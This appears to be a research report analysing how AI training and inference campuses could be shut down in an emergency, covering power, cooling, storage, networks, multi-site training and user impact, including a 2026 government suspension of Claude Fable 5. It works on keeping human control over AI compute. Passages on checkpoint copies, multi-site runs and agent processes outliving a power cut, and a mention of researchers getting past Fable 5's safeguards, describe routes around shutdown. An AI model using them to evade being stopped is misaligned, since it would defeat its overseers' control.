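The lost work is only about 6% of the total, so waiting for the engineers to write a fresh checkpoint before a long shutdown saves OpenAI less than $1 million. That is a weak reason to wait if the model is doing something dangerous.

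If the shutdown were a false alarm and Crusoe restored the power after ten minutes, the loss would still be about $3.4 million, mostly from the restart. The checkpoint interval also matters more in a false alarm. With a checkpoint every six hours, a cut just before the next one would mean repeating $6.9 million of work, bringing the total loss to more than $9 million. An operator who expects false alarms would want frequent checkpoints and a well-practised restart.

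The example assumes that the checkpoint survives and that the restart works the first time. It also leaves out losses from releasing a model later than planned. All of these losses would fall on OpenAI, or perhaps on Oracle, depending on their contract. Both companies are parties to the project, so a training run is probably the least harmful thing to shut down at a dedicated site.

Checkpoints also make a shutdown easy to undo. If OpenAI keeps a copy outside Abilene, it could resume the run at another site with enough free chips. It already trains models on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, where it also uses MRC. Cutting the power in Abilene would delay the run, but ending it for good would also require control of the copies.

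### The reported outage in early 2026

Abilene may already have had an unplanned shutdown. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Bloomberg report that winter weather had disrupted part of the liquid-cooling system earlier in the year and forced several buildings offline for multiple days. According to ServerNews, Bloomberg's sources were unnamed and said the outage had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

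Neither company seems to have confirmed it. Crusoe answered that the two were working closely together, which doesn't settle whether the cooling failed. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* says that on 9 March Oracle called recent media coverage of the site "false and incorrect". The quoted part of Oracle's reply doesn't specifically address an outage. That coverage had also reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped an expansion of the site, and OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, publicly confirmed that OpenAI had decided against expanding. So Oracle's general denial is weak evidence against the outage.

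"Several buildings" is puzzling, because only two were in service at the time. The sources may have meant both, or may have included buildings where Oracle was still installing equipment. If both working buildings went down, OpenAI lost the whole site for days.

The accounts mention no effect on anyone outside OpenAI. That would fit a site used mostly for training, or one whose users OpenAI could serve from elsewhere. But it is little evidence of what a shutdown would do today, because the two buildings had 206 MW, a quarter of what Epoch AI now estimates for the site, and OpenAI may now rely on Abilene much more.

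If the report is right, it also shows how much control Crusoe has as operator. Chips packed this densely overheat quickly without coolant, so whoever operates the pumps can stop the site while the electricity is still on.

### Microsoft next door

The expansion that OpenAI and Oracle dropped would have taken the site from the 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of its first eight buildings to about 2 GW, counting cooling and other overheads. The Decoder reports that Oracle had wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings, but the extra power was at least a year away and OpenAI preferred to put Nvidia's next generation of chips in another data center. Bloomberg's sources also blamed financing difficulties and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its needs. Katti said only that OpenAI had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere and had more than half a dozen sites under development.

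Microsoft took the space within weeks. On 27 March, Crusoe (2026) announced two new buildings for Microsoft beside the existing ones, each with 336 MW of IT power, and expected to switch on the first in mid-2027. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large AI sites, describes the deal as six undeveloped buildings with 700 MW. The capacity is probably the same, since Crusoe's two buildings total 672 MW. Crusoe seems to have replaced the six planned buildings with two much larger ones.

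So the wider site will have a second user, Microsoft. *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (Associated Press, via WTOP News, 2026) notes that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and used to be its only cloud provider, but that the two increasingly develop AI separately. Crusoe says the new buildings will run AI work "for Microsoft", which could mean Microsoft's own models or those of its customers.

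A shutdown on one side could affect the other if they share infrastructure, but their power supplies look mostly separate. Crusoe is building a 900 MW plant and a battery system for Microsoft's buildings, enough to run them without the grid. The older campus has two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW, which together match the 1.2 GW its eight buildings need, so they would have little to spare for Microsoft. Crusoe also says the new plant will support the grid, which presumably requires a grid connection, but Crusoe hasn't said whether that connection shares equipment with OpenAI's side.

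Whether the networks will be linked is even less certain. Microsoft's buildings may be close enough to join the network that links OpenAI's chips, and both companies helped develop MRC. But that network belongs to Oracle, which competes with Microsoft in cloud services, so a direct link seems unlikely unless OpenAI also rents some of Microsoft's new chips.

The clearest link between the two campuses is Crusoe, which operates the older one and is building the new one. The same staff may end up looking after both. An order to shut down "the Abilene site" would be clear enough today, but from mid-2027 it could also take Microsoft's computing there offline unless whoever gives the order names the buildings.

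## AI campuses inside the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own AI chips and run large public clouds, so each could put a model in the same building, network or control plane as a hospital's records. They differ in how much they mix AI with other cloud work. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, seems to have a single AI customer. Microsoft's Fairwater sites have several customers, all doing AI work. Google's campuses around Omaha and Columbus combine AI with web search, video and the servers of ordinary cloud customers.

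### New Carlisle: one customer on Amazon's own chips

New Carlisle is the largest known part of Project Rainier, a group of AI sites that Amazon developed with Anthropic. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* put the campus at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and projected 1,925 MW for early 2028. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them.

The chips are Trainium2s, which Amazon designs itself. According to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, the designers worked with Anthropic's engineers and tailored the chip to a complex like this one. Amazon puts 16 chips in a server and links four servers into a unit of 64 with very fast cables. A second network connects these units within and between buildings. As in Abilene, one training run can therefore occupy several buildings, and a power cut to one can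 interrupt the work in the rest.

Anthropic is probably the only AI customer in New Carlisle. *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*, from the trade publication Converge Digest, reported that the first seven buildings held nearly 500,000 chips, "all dedicated" to Claude. Amazon itself says that Anthropic is using the cluster, which leaves room for other customers. Epoch AI names only Anthropic at New Carlisle and does not label its use of the site "speculative", as Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* does for Anthropic's use of a campus in Canton, Mississippi.

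This evidence doesn't show whether ordinary servers share the campus. They do share Amazon's New Albany campuses, where Epoch AI counted less than half of the IT power as AI. In New Carlisle, Amazon turned farmland into seven working buildings in less than a year for this one project, and it had little reason to fill them with web servers. But it plans 30 buildings drawing up to 2.2 GW, and it could use some of the later ones for other customers.

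A shutdown would involve fewer companies than one in Abilene. Amazon owns the chips and operates the data centers and cloud software, so its staff could probably end a job, close Anthropic's account or cut the power without going through a landlord.

Rainier is tied to Amazon's ordinary cloud through software. Amazon describes it as a cluster within EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), which rents virtual machines to any business. Anthropic's machines in New Carlisle therefore probably start and stop through the same kind of control plane as an online shop's. In its description, Amazon doesn't name a region or explain whether the campus has its own control plane.

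If the campus shares a control plane with a region, a fault in the region could stop Anthropic from starting machines in New Carlisle. A power cut at the campus should leave the region working, because Amazon probably wouldn't run the software for thousands of businesses from halls it built for one customer's AI chips. However, outsiders can't rule out that the two share a storage system or a network link.

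For Anthropic itself, the loss would be large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI's history of the largest sites puts New Carlisle at about 470,000 at the time. If Anthropic used all of them, the campus supplied about 40% of its computing. The 90% confidence interval for Anthropic's total runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million, so the share could have been between 27% and 56%.

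### Fairwater: a supercomputer with ordinary servers beside it

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a family of AI data centers. Two are operating, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), Fairwater works as a single supercomputer, whereas a typical cloud site runs many small, independent workloads, such as websites, email and business software.

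The difference is mainly in the network. An ordinary cloud customer may need three servers that exchange data with each other, and wants them isolated from other customers' servers. A training run needs hundreds of thousands of chips that can all exchange results quickly. Each Fairwater site therefore has what Microsoft calls a flat network, in which data passes through very few switches between any two chips. The buildings have two stories because stacking the racks shortens the cables.

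Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the power of a rack as about 140 kilowatts (kW), for up to 72 chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the whole site at 636 megawatts of IT power and 769,000 H100-equivalents. If such racks used all of that power, the site would have about 4,500 of them, with some 327,000 chips. A row of racks draws 1,360 kW, so switching off one row would stop only about 700 chips. To stop a large job this way, an operator would have to know which rows it was using and switch off hundreds of them.

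That would be hard to know in advance because Microsoft moves different kinds of AI work between sites to keep the chips busy. SpaceX may do something similar between customers at Colossus 2.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists the chips' users as OpenAI, Microsoft's Superintelligence Team, Copilot and "other leading AI workloads". Herrera (2025), summarising his Wall Street Journal report, adds the French developer Mistral AI and Musk's xAI as future users of the Atlanta site. His summary is available as a repost, and ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters* quotes the Journal as saying the same. Both rely on the Journal, however, and Epoch AI lists only OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users. Mistral and xAI may have taken a small share, or their plans may have changed.

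Microsoft rents the Atlanta site from QTS, which built it. While the fourth building was still being commissioned, Epoch AI saw the shells of two more going up on the campus and couldn't tell whether Microsoft would occupy them. As in Abilene, a campus-wide cut might one day include another company's buildings.

Fairwater Atlanta would be unusually easy to stop from outside. Microsoft left out the usual batteries and generators for the AI chips there because it considers the local grid reliable enough. It aims for power 99.99% of the time (about 53 minutes of outage a year) for the price of a site designed for 99.9% (nearly nine hours). The site has some energy storage to smooth rapid swings in demand, but this would probably power the chips only briefly. If the electricity company disconnected the site, the chips should stop almost at once.

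Microsoft's description covers only the chips. The storage and ordinary servers beside them may well have batteries and generators, since a sudden loss of power could damage data. That would suit a shutdown, because the model would stop while its checkpoints stayed accessible.

This second set of equipment is large. Microsoft writes that an AI cluster needs an "entirely separate datacenter infrastructure" to store and process its data, and that the storage systems in Wisconsin are as long as five football fields. Over 90% of the capacity is liquid-cooled, and the rest consists of traditional servers cooled with outside air. Microsoft reports exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and millions of processor cores across the Fairwater network.

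In a photo caption, Microsoft describes the Wisconsin storage building as dedicated to the AI data center, so cutting its power shouldn't take anyone's email offline. The software is less separate. To supply data to the AI chips fast enough, Microsoft rebuilt parts of Azure Blob Storage, which it also sells to ordinary customers. A faulty update could affect both AI and ordinary customers, even if their data is on separate disks.

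### Google's mixed campuses

Google designs its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it uses for its own models and rents to cloud customers. Many TPUs are in two clusters of campuses, one around Omaha, Nebraska, and one around Columbus, Ohio. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, mostly for spring 2026.

| Cluster | Site | AI compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Omaha | Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 160,000 |
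| Omaha | Omaha | 140,000 |
| Omaha | Lincoln | 130,000 |
| Omaha | Papillion | 80,000 |
| Columbus | New Albany | 324,000 |
| Columbus | Columbus | 220,000 |
| Columbus | Lancaster | 87,000 |

The totals are about 510,000 around Omaha and 631,000 around Columbus. Both clusters have less AI compute than New Carlisle, but they also have a good deal of other computing. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's Columbus sites total more than 1 GW, with about 500 MW for AI. The figure is secondhand, but it is compatible with Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*, which puts the AI power at that one site at 333 MW. If the estimate is right, shutting down the whole Columbus cluster would stop about one megawatt of other computing for every megawatt of AI.

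Google's pages confirm the mixture but don't give proportions. Google's *Frequently asked questions* says that its data centers collectively run all of the company's products, including Gmail, and support hospitals, schools and fire departments. A caption in Google's German-language photo gallery, *Stöbern Sie in unserer Fotogalerie*, connects the Council Bluffs site specifically with Search and YouTube.

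The evidence is better for the public cloud. Google's us-central1 region is in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and its us-east5 region is in Columbus, Ohio. Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* lists TPUs in three ordinary zones of the Iowa region and two of the Ohio region, so a customer can rent an AI chip in the same zone as a web server.

Two machines in the same zone don't necessarily share a hall, since a zone can have several buildings. Epoch AI appears to count all four working buildings in New Albany as AI buildings. If so, Google separates the two kinds of work by building there, but Epoch AI's evidence is mostly cooling equipment, which can't confirm that. Google's *Central Ohio* names three data-center communities, and the region has three zones, but neither Google page matches the zones to the communities.

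Google has begun to move some rented AI chips away from its ordinary servers. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes special zones for AI work, each some distance from the rest of its region. One in Lincoln belongs to the Council Bluffs region and one in Austin belongs to the Dallas region. By August 2026 Google had added a third in Europe. Google limits how customers can create machines without AI chips in these zones and recommends that they keep other work in the standard ones. A power cut to the Lincoln zone should therefore affect few ordinary customers.

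The software is still shared. Each AI zone has a "parent", a standard zone. The AI zone follows its parent's schedule of software updates and may use some of its infrastructure. Google warns that a fault in the parent can also affect the AI zone, and advises customers not to use one as the backup for the other. Lincoln could therefore fail along with Council Bluffs, even though the two are physically separate.

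The new zones have also caused trouble for researchers who had not asked for an AI chip. When Google added the zones, its own service for running large batches of jobs didn't recognise the one in Lincoln. Some jobs in the Iowa region then failed on Terra, a platform for biomedical research, as Cerrato told users in *Error 400*. Nobody had shut anything down, and the error was easy enough to work around, but it reached these researchers because the whole region shared a list of zones.

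Users are also hard to count at Lincoln. Epoch AI links Google's site there to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while Google's cloud documentation lists TPUs in Lincoln as available to outside customers. The laboratory and the customers may be using different buildings. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's total compute in December 2025 at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other AI products.

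The cloud documentation covers what customers can rent. It doesn't describe the software that assigns machines to Google DeepMind's own training runs or indicate whether the same software assigns machines to Search and YouTube. If it does, Google could probably stop a training job without disrupting the other services, but all of them would be at risk if the software were compromised. An operator who then cut the power by hand would have to choose buildings carefully.

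### The ordinary computers that AI needs

A model's calculations run on AI chips, but much of the work around them doesn't. The clearest example is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software. When an agent writes and tests a program, the model runs on an AI chip, but the program usually runs on an ordinary processor, or CPU. The web browser and database that the agent uses usually run on CPUs too.

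Training an agent multiplies this need. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software checks each result, and the training run adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt usually needs its own virtual machine so that attempts can't interfere with each other. A hypothetical developer running 200,000 attempts at once, each on a four-core machine, would need 800,000 cores. That is fewer than the "millions" of cores Microsoft counts for Fairwater, although Microsoft says only that they are for "operational compute tasks" and doesn't mention agents.

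The ordinary machines don't have to be near the AI chips, because an agent can wait a few hundredths of a second for a program to answer. Google's rules let customers create few ordinary machines in its AI zones. If a customer trains an agent on TPUs in Lincoln, the agent's attempts will probably run in Council Bluffs, among the servers of ordinary businesses.

An agent's model and its virtual machines can even run in different companies' clouds. OpenAI uses Microsoft's Fairwater sites and signed a separate computing agreement with Amazon in November 2025. Suppose it ran a model at Fairwater and the agent's virtual machines in an Amazon region. If Microsoft cut the power at Fairwater, the model could no longer send instructions, but programs it had already started on Amazon's machines could keep copying files or sending messages without it. Amazon would have to find and stop those machines,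 and it couldn't cut their power without also cutting off the other customers in the hall.

A dedicated campus therefore isolates only part of an agent. The rest runs on shared servers, where only a software shutoff, such as closing the customer's account, would avoid disrupting other customers.

Storage creates a similar split. Google recommends that customers keep training data and checkpoints in the standard zones and use storage inside the AI zone as a fast temporary copy. Consider what this means for a run in Lincoln:

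- If Google cuts power to Lincoln, the run stops, but the latest checkpoint remains available in the standard zones. The developer could restart the run wherever it can get enough suitable chips.
- If the storage in the standard zones fails, the run in Lincoln can continue until it needs data that isn't in the temporary copy. It also can't save a new checkpoint in the usual place, so the amount of work at risk grows by the hour.

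The main storage at Fairwater Wisconsin is beside the chips, so cutting power to the whole campus would take the storage offline too, unless it has backup power. The disks would keep the developer's checkpoints, but the developer couldn't read them until the power returned. It could restart sooner only if it had a copy at another site.

### One training run on several campuses

Until recently a large training run had to fit on one site. Microsoft argues that the largest runs now need more chips than one site has the land and power to support. It has therefore connected its AI sites through a private fiber network, the AI Wide Area Network, which carries only AI traffic. Microsoft added about 120,000 miles of fiber in one year, increasing its total by more than 25%.

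The Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Light in glass fiber travels about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them and more than 11 to make the round trip. This delay is long for chips that exchange data thousands of times in a single training step. Engineers therefore want to keep such chips in one building and have the campuses exchange results less often.

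The damage from a cut depends on how engineers divide the training run. Each campus can hold a complete copy of the model and train it on different data, with the campuses regularly combining their changes. If one campus stops, the other can carry on alone, perhaps after a restart, because it still has a complete model. Engineers can also put different parts of the model on different campuses, but then neither campus can continue without the other. If one stopped, engineers would have to load a checkpoint and fit the whole model onto the remaining chips.

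With a complete copy on each campus, the delay is simple to estimate:

new time to finish = old time to finish × total compute ÷ compute still running

Suppose a training run uses every AI chip at both Fairwater sites and has 30 days left. Epoch AI's estimates for May 2026 are 769,000 H100-equivalents in Atlanta and about 450,000 in Wisconsin. If Atlanta shut down, Wisconsin would have 37% of the original compute and would need 81 days to finish. If Wisconsin shut down, Atlanta would need 48 days. These figures are rough because no run would use every chip and engineers might need time to adjust the settings. But shutting down the larger campus would delay the model by less than two months, and stopping the run entirely would require shutting down both.

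That could be difficult in practice because the sites are in different states and presumably have different electricity suppliers. A Georgia court's order might not be enforceable in Wisconsin, at least not quickly, and Microsoft could bring in a third site. Microsoft's cooperation matters more than control of any single campus because the company could act at every site at once.

Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, said in November 2025 that a network of sites was supporting one job. But in the same article Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said nobody had yet needed to train across regions, because nobody had reached the necessary scale. Epoch AI's timeline supports Russinovich's more cautious account. It shows no AI compute in service at the Wisconsin Fairwater site in January 2026 and about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April, so Wisconsin and the other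 Fairwater site, in Atlanta, probably couldn't have shared a large run in November 2025. Atlanta could have worked with Microsoft's older supercomputers, which are on the same network.

The hardware for a two-site training run has been in place since April 2026, but Microsoft doesn't name a model it trained this way in its articles. It also describes a looser kind of cooperation between sites. Training now includes several jobs, such as pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data. Microsoft can run these jobs at different sites, and they need to exchange far less data with each other than the chips within a single job do. Stopping one site might then halt one job while the others continued.

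The public evidence is thinner for Google. Data Center Richness gives the Omaha and Columbus clusters as examples of what SemiAnalysis calls AI supercomputers, which spread training across several campuses. The claim is plausible because the campuses in each cluster are much closer together than Wisconsin and Atlanta, but it comes from a newsletter's summary of another firm's video, and no specific training run is identified. A planner should assume that a training run could continue in Columbus or Lancaster if only New Albany were shut down.

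Project Rainier also has several sites. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites an unnamed source who placed them in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Amazon's network connects its Trainium2 units across data centers, but Amazon doesn't claim that one run spans the three states. Albergotti also reports that most of the chips do inference. Anthropic can spread that work over several states without these difficulties because inference tolerates slow links.

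### What a campus-wide cut would hit

The table assumes that someone cuts all power to a campus, including power from any batteries and generators. The middle column lists uses that the companies have described. The last column is based on press reports, outside estimates or reasoning from the design.

| Campus | Documented uses | Reported or inferred effects |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Claude's training and inference | No other AI customer loses chips; Amazon's ordinary regions keep running |
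| Fairwater, Atlanta or Wisconsin | OpenAI's work, Microsoft's own models and Copilot | Mistral AI and xAI lose chips if they took space in Atlanta |
| Google in Council Bluffs | Search, YouTube and a public cloud region | Google DeepMind's work slows; the AI zone in Lincoln may fail too |
| Google in the Columbus area | A public cloud region that also rents out TPUs | Google DeepMind's work slows; about half of the lost computing isn't AI |

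The collateral damage from shutting down New Carlisle would fall almost entirely on people who use Claude. Anthropic could move some of their usage to Amazon's two Mississippi sites, but only if it already has the chips there and isn't using all of them. Together the two sites have about 384,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half of New Carlisle's capacity.

Shutting down Fairwater would disrupt service for many users, including office workers who use Copilot and perhaps the customers of a rival developer. Microsoft's network should let it move some of that work to other AI sites that have free capacity. Microsoft would have to decide whose work to move first, and customers that compete with it or OpenAI might have to wait.

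On 29 March 2025, one of the three zones in Google's Columbus region lost grid power, and its backup batteries also failed. According to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*, more than 20 cloud services slowed down or stopped for six hours and ten minutes. The copy of Google's status report in IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2025) lists virtual machines, disks, databases and the system that checks who may log in among the affected services. The other two zones were unaffected.

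The trouble still spread beyond the zone's own customers. MongoDB, which sells databases that run on Google's machines, warned in *Atlas Cluster Creation and Modification Delays in GCP Ohio (us-east5) region* (2025) of delays in creating or changing databases anywhere in the region. Some of its affected customers may not have known which of Google's zones MongoDB depended on.

That zone also had AI chips by August, if not earlier. Google Cloud's *Region dan zona TPU*, an Indonesian version of its TPU list, listed a recent type of TPU there as "single-tenant", which presumably means one customer had reserved the chips. Google has since removed the entry from its public list, so the chips may be gone, or the customer may still have them. If Google had cut power to the whole zone to stop that customer's model, the ordinary businesses there would have lost the same services they lost in March.

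## Claude and ChatGPT: what users lose when the model stops

If an AI model ran on a dedicated campus, stopping it would leave a web shop's rented servers running. But a shop that uses Claude or ChatGPT to answer customer emails would lose that help wherever the chips are, unless the developer can serve the model from somewhere else.

### Where the models run

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Some of these providers also sell access to the companies' models. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own website and programming tools, or through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

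One model can run on dedicated AI campuses and in shared cloud regions at the same time, so customers can't tell from the seller's name where the model is running. A hospital that buys Claude through Google Cloud, for example, might get its answers from an ordinary Google region or from a site that Google built for AI.

When a request arrives, software sends it to a group of chips that has the model loaded and room for more work. Those chips don't have to be nearby, since inference can run over slow links, but contracts and privacy laws may restrict where they are. A European bank that has to keep its data in Europe can't let a provider send its questions to Indiana. After losing a campus, a developer might be able to serve most individual users from other sites but still have to leave some businesses without service.

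Users can also lose access to a model while its chips are working normally. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025.

### Who depends on them

OpenAI serves around one billion people, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic gives a looser figure for Claude. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026), the company described that model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been out for three days, so Anthropic presumably meant everyone who could have selected it.

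Many people also depend on these models without having an account. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products with it for clients in finance, healthcare and government. DXC Technology plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines use.

If the model stopped, the harm to such a bank would depend on how the bank uses it. If Claude only drafts letters, staff can write them themselves. If the bank requires a Claude fraud check on every large payment, those payments may have to wait. The announcements don't give enough detail to tell which kind of use is more common.

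Programmers would probably feel a shutdown sooner than most users. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* cites Anthropic's claim that the average developer spends at least 20 hours a week, about half a working week, with its programming tool, Claude Code. That average presumably includes only developers who use the tool.

### Why "training campus" is an unreliable label

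Users might well notice if one of the largest AI sites closed, because these sites may not be used only for training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for inference. Research and training had taken the larger share in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the computing in the research half went to experiments, and a smaller part to the final training runs that produce a finished model. Developers also use some inference themselves, to test their models, generate training data and help their staff.

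These shares describe OpenAI's whole fleet. Some sites might only run training and others only serve users, or every site might do both, and the mix can change within hours. An official ordering all "training campuses" to close would need a current list of jobs from each operator to know whether the order would interrupt ChatGPT.

### Whether other chips could take over

What users lose when a site stops depends on how busy the developer's other chips are. If users were already occupying nearly all of them, the remaining sites can't absorb the extra requests:

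share of requests unanswered = 1 − (capacity still running ÷ capacity users were occupying)

If the result is negative, the remaining chips can handle every request and the share is zero. The table gives the share for some invented cases, assuming that any site can answer any request.

| Inference capacity lost | Chips 60% busy before | Chips 80% busy before | Chips 95% busy before |
|---|---|---|---|
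| 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 0% | 6% | 21% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% | 37% |

In the spring of 2026, before it rented Colossus 1, Anthropic was probably near the right-hand column. The Decoder reports that customers were complaining of outages as well as usage limits. If a developer in that position lost a big site, it would have to ration the model for everyone, including customers whose requests had never gone to that site.

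A developer can replace lost inference capacity by diverting computing power from research. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If these were still split evenly, roughly 870,000 were serving users and as many were doing research. Abilene's two working buildings had 255,000 of the total. If all of those had been serving users and the buildings had lost power, OpenAI would have lost 29% of its inference capacity, but it could have replaced all of it by giving up 29% of its research capacity.

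Switching research chips to serving users would take time. Engineers would have to stop the research jobs, copy the model to those machines and direct users' requests there, and some of the chips might be too old for the newest model. The developer would also have to be willing to give up research capacity. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was using so much compute (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It turned away paying customers, so either it couldn't easily move more research chips or it didn't want to.

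Rivals could take some of the displaced users. On the figures above, OpenAI used about 870 H100-equivalents per million users. If a tenth of its billion users moved to Claude and used it as heavily, Anthropic would need about 87,000 more H100-equivalents, or 7% of all the compute it had at the end of 2025. If all of them moved, it would need 73%. A rival with spare compute could help during a partial outage but couldn't replace ChatGPT, and a company that is already turning away new subscribers can't promise to help at all.

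### Studies of people who lost access

Few researchers have measured what people lose when a model stops, and the losses they have found are smaller than one might expect. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT created a natural experiment because programmers there lost access for reasons unrelated to their work. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study of the ban that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' code, although less experienced users produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

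That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which programmers gained an AI coding assistant. *Beyond Code* also cites Peng and colleagues (2023), who found that programmers completed a task about 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. In a field experiment at two companies, programmers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks.

The results may not conflict. The Italian study covered a short period, and a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance if people's output varies a lot from day to day. Some Italians may have switched to another tool. A programmer who finishes one set exercise in half the time also doesn't necessarily double their weekly output, since much of the week is spent in meetings and working out what to build.

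*When ChatGPT is gone: Creativity reverts and homogeneity persists* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which 61 university students were randomly assigned to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT over seven days, then surveyed a month later. Students who had used ChatGPT lost the boost in creativity when they lost access to it, but their ideas continued to resemble each other's. A shutdown would therefore end the creative benefit straight away but leave users' ideas just as similar.

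Oh and colleagues studied people who were far more dependent on AI. They asked 11 frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without any language model, and excluded one who broke the rules. The other ten wrote 200 diary entries, mostly at moments when they wanted to use one. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or dropped them. Others accepted lower-quality work, such as an email to a professor in unpolished English. An English teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer.

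Several of them also felt the work was more their own, and some got better help from colleagues than they had from a chatbot.

A study of ten people can't show how common these effects are, and the researchers didn't measure output. The design probably understates the harm. Participants knew in advance when the four days would begin, which nobody knows before an emergency shutdown. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had a coding assignment that week, because she didn't think she could do it without ChatGPT. People with the most to lose were therefore likely to stay out of the study.

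*Generative AI in Action* (2026) provides an indirect measure from a larger company. It reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where some staff got an AI assistant. Access to the assistant cut the time they took to identify a customer's problem by 8.2% (3.2 seconds) and the length of the whole chat by 1.1% (5.7 seconds). Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell from about 35% to just under 34%. Customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

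If the assistant stopped and its effect reversed, 10,000 chats, which now take more than 1,400 hours in total, would take about 16 hours longer. Alibaba could easily manage the extra time. But the estimate covers everyone who had access, including staff who rarely used the assistant, so regular users probably gained more. The slowdown would also be worse if Alibaba had since dismissed some staff or hired people who had never worked without the assistant.

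In all these studies a person was still there to do the work, and none covers a company where the model deals with customers alone. The older studies were also done when people used these models much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The Italian result is therefore weak evidence of what a stop would do today, especially to programmers who now have an agent write most of their code.

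### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners who used it to find and fix security flaws under Project Glasswing. The date is from Anthropic's two announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
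|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | The government's order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow |

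Fable 5 and Mythos were unavailable for 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). The order behind the outage came from the Department of Commerce, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model find software flaws.

The order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for Americans too. Those Americans were bystanders, much like a bank in a mixed data hall, but moving the model to a separate building wouldn't have helped them because Anthropic still couldn't have told its users apart.

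The company's other models stayed available, so the chips presumably kept running older versions of Claude. A power cut at New Carlisle, by contrast, would have stopped every Claude model on that campus but left Fable 5 running at any other site that had it.

People could switch to an older Claude model or to a rival's, and they would have lost very little for the task that had caused the alarm. Anthropic reports that the less capable models it tested, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the order was unnecessary, and a test on a few flaws doesn't show that those models were as good as Fable 5 at everything else. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it, and most still had whatever they had been using the week before.

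Mythos 5's users probably lost more. Anthropic considers it better than any other model at finding security flaws, so its users had no equal substitute. They went without it for at least two weeks, and any flaws they would have found in that time went unfixed for longer. Nobody seems to have published a count of those flaws.

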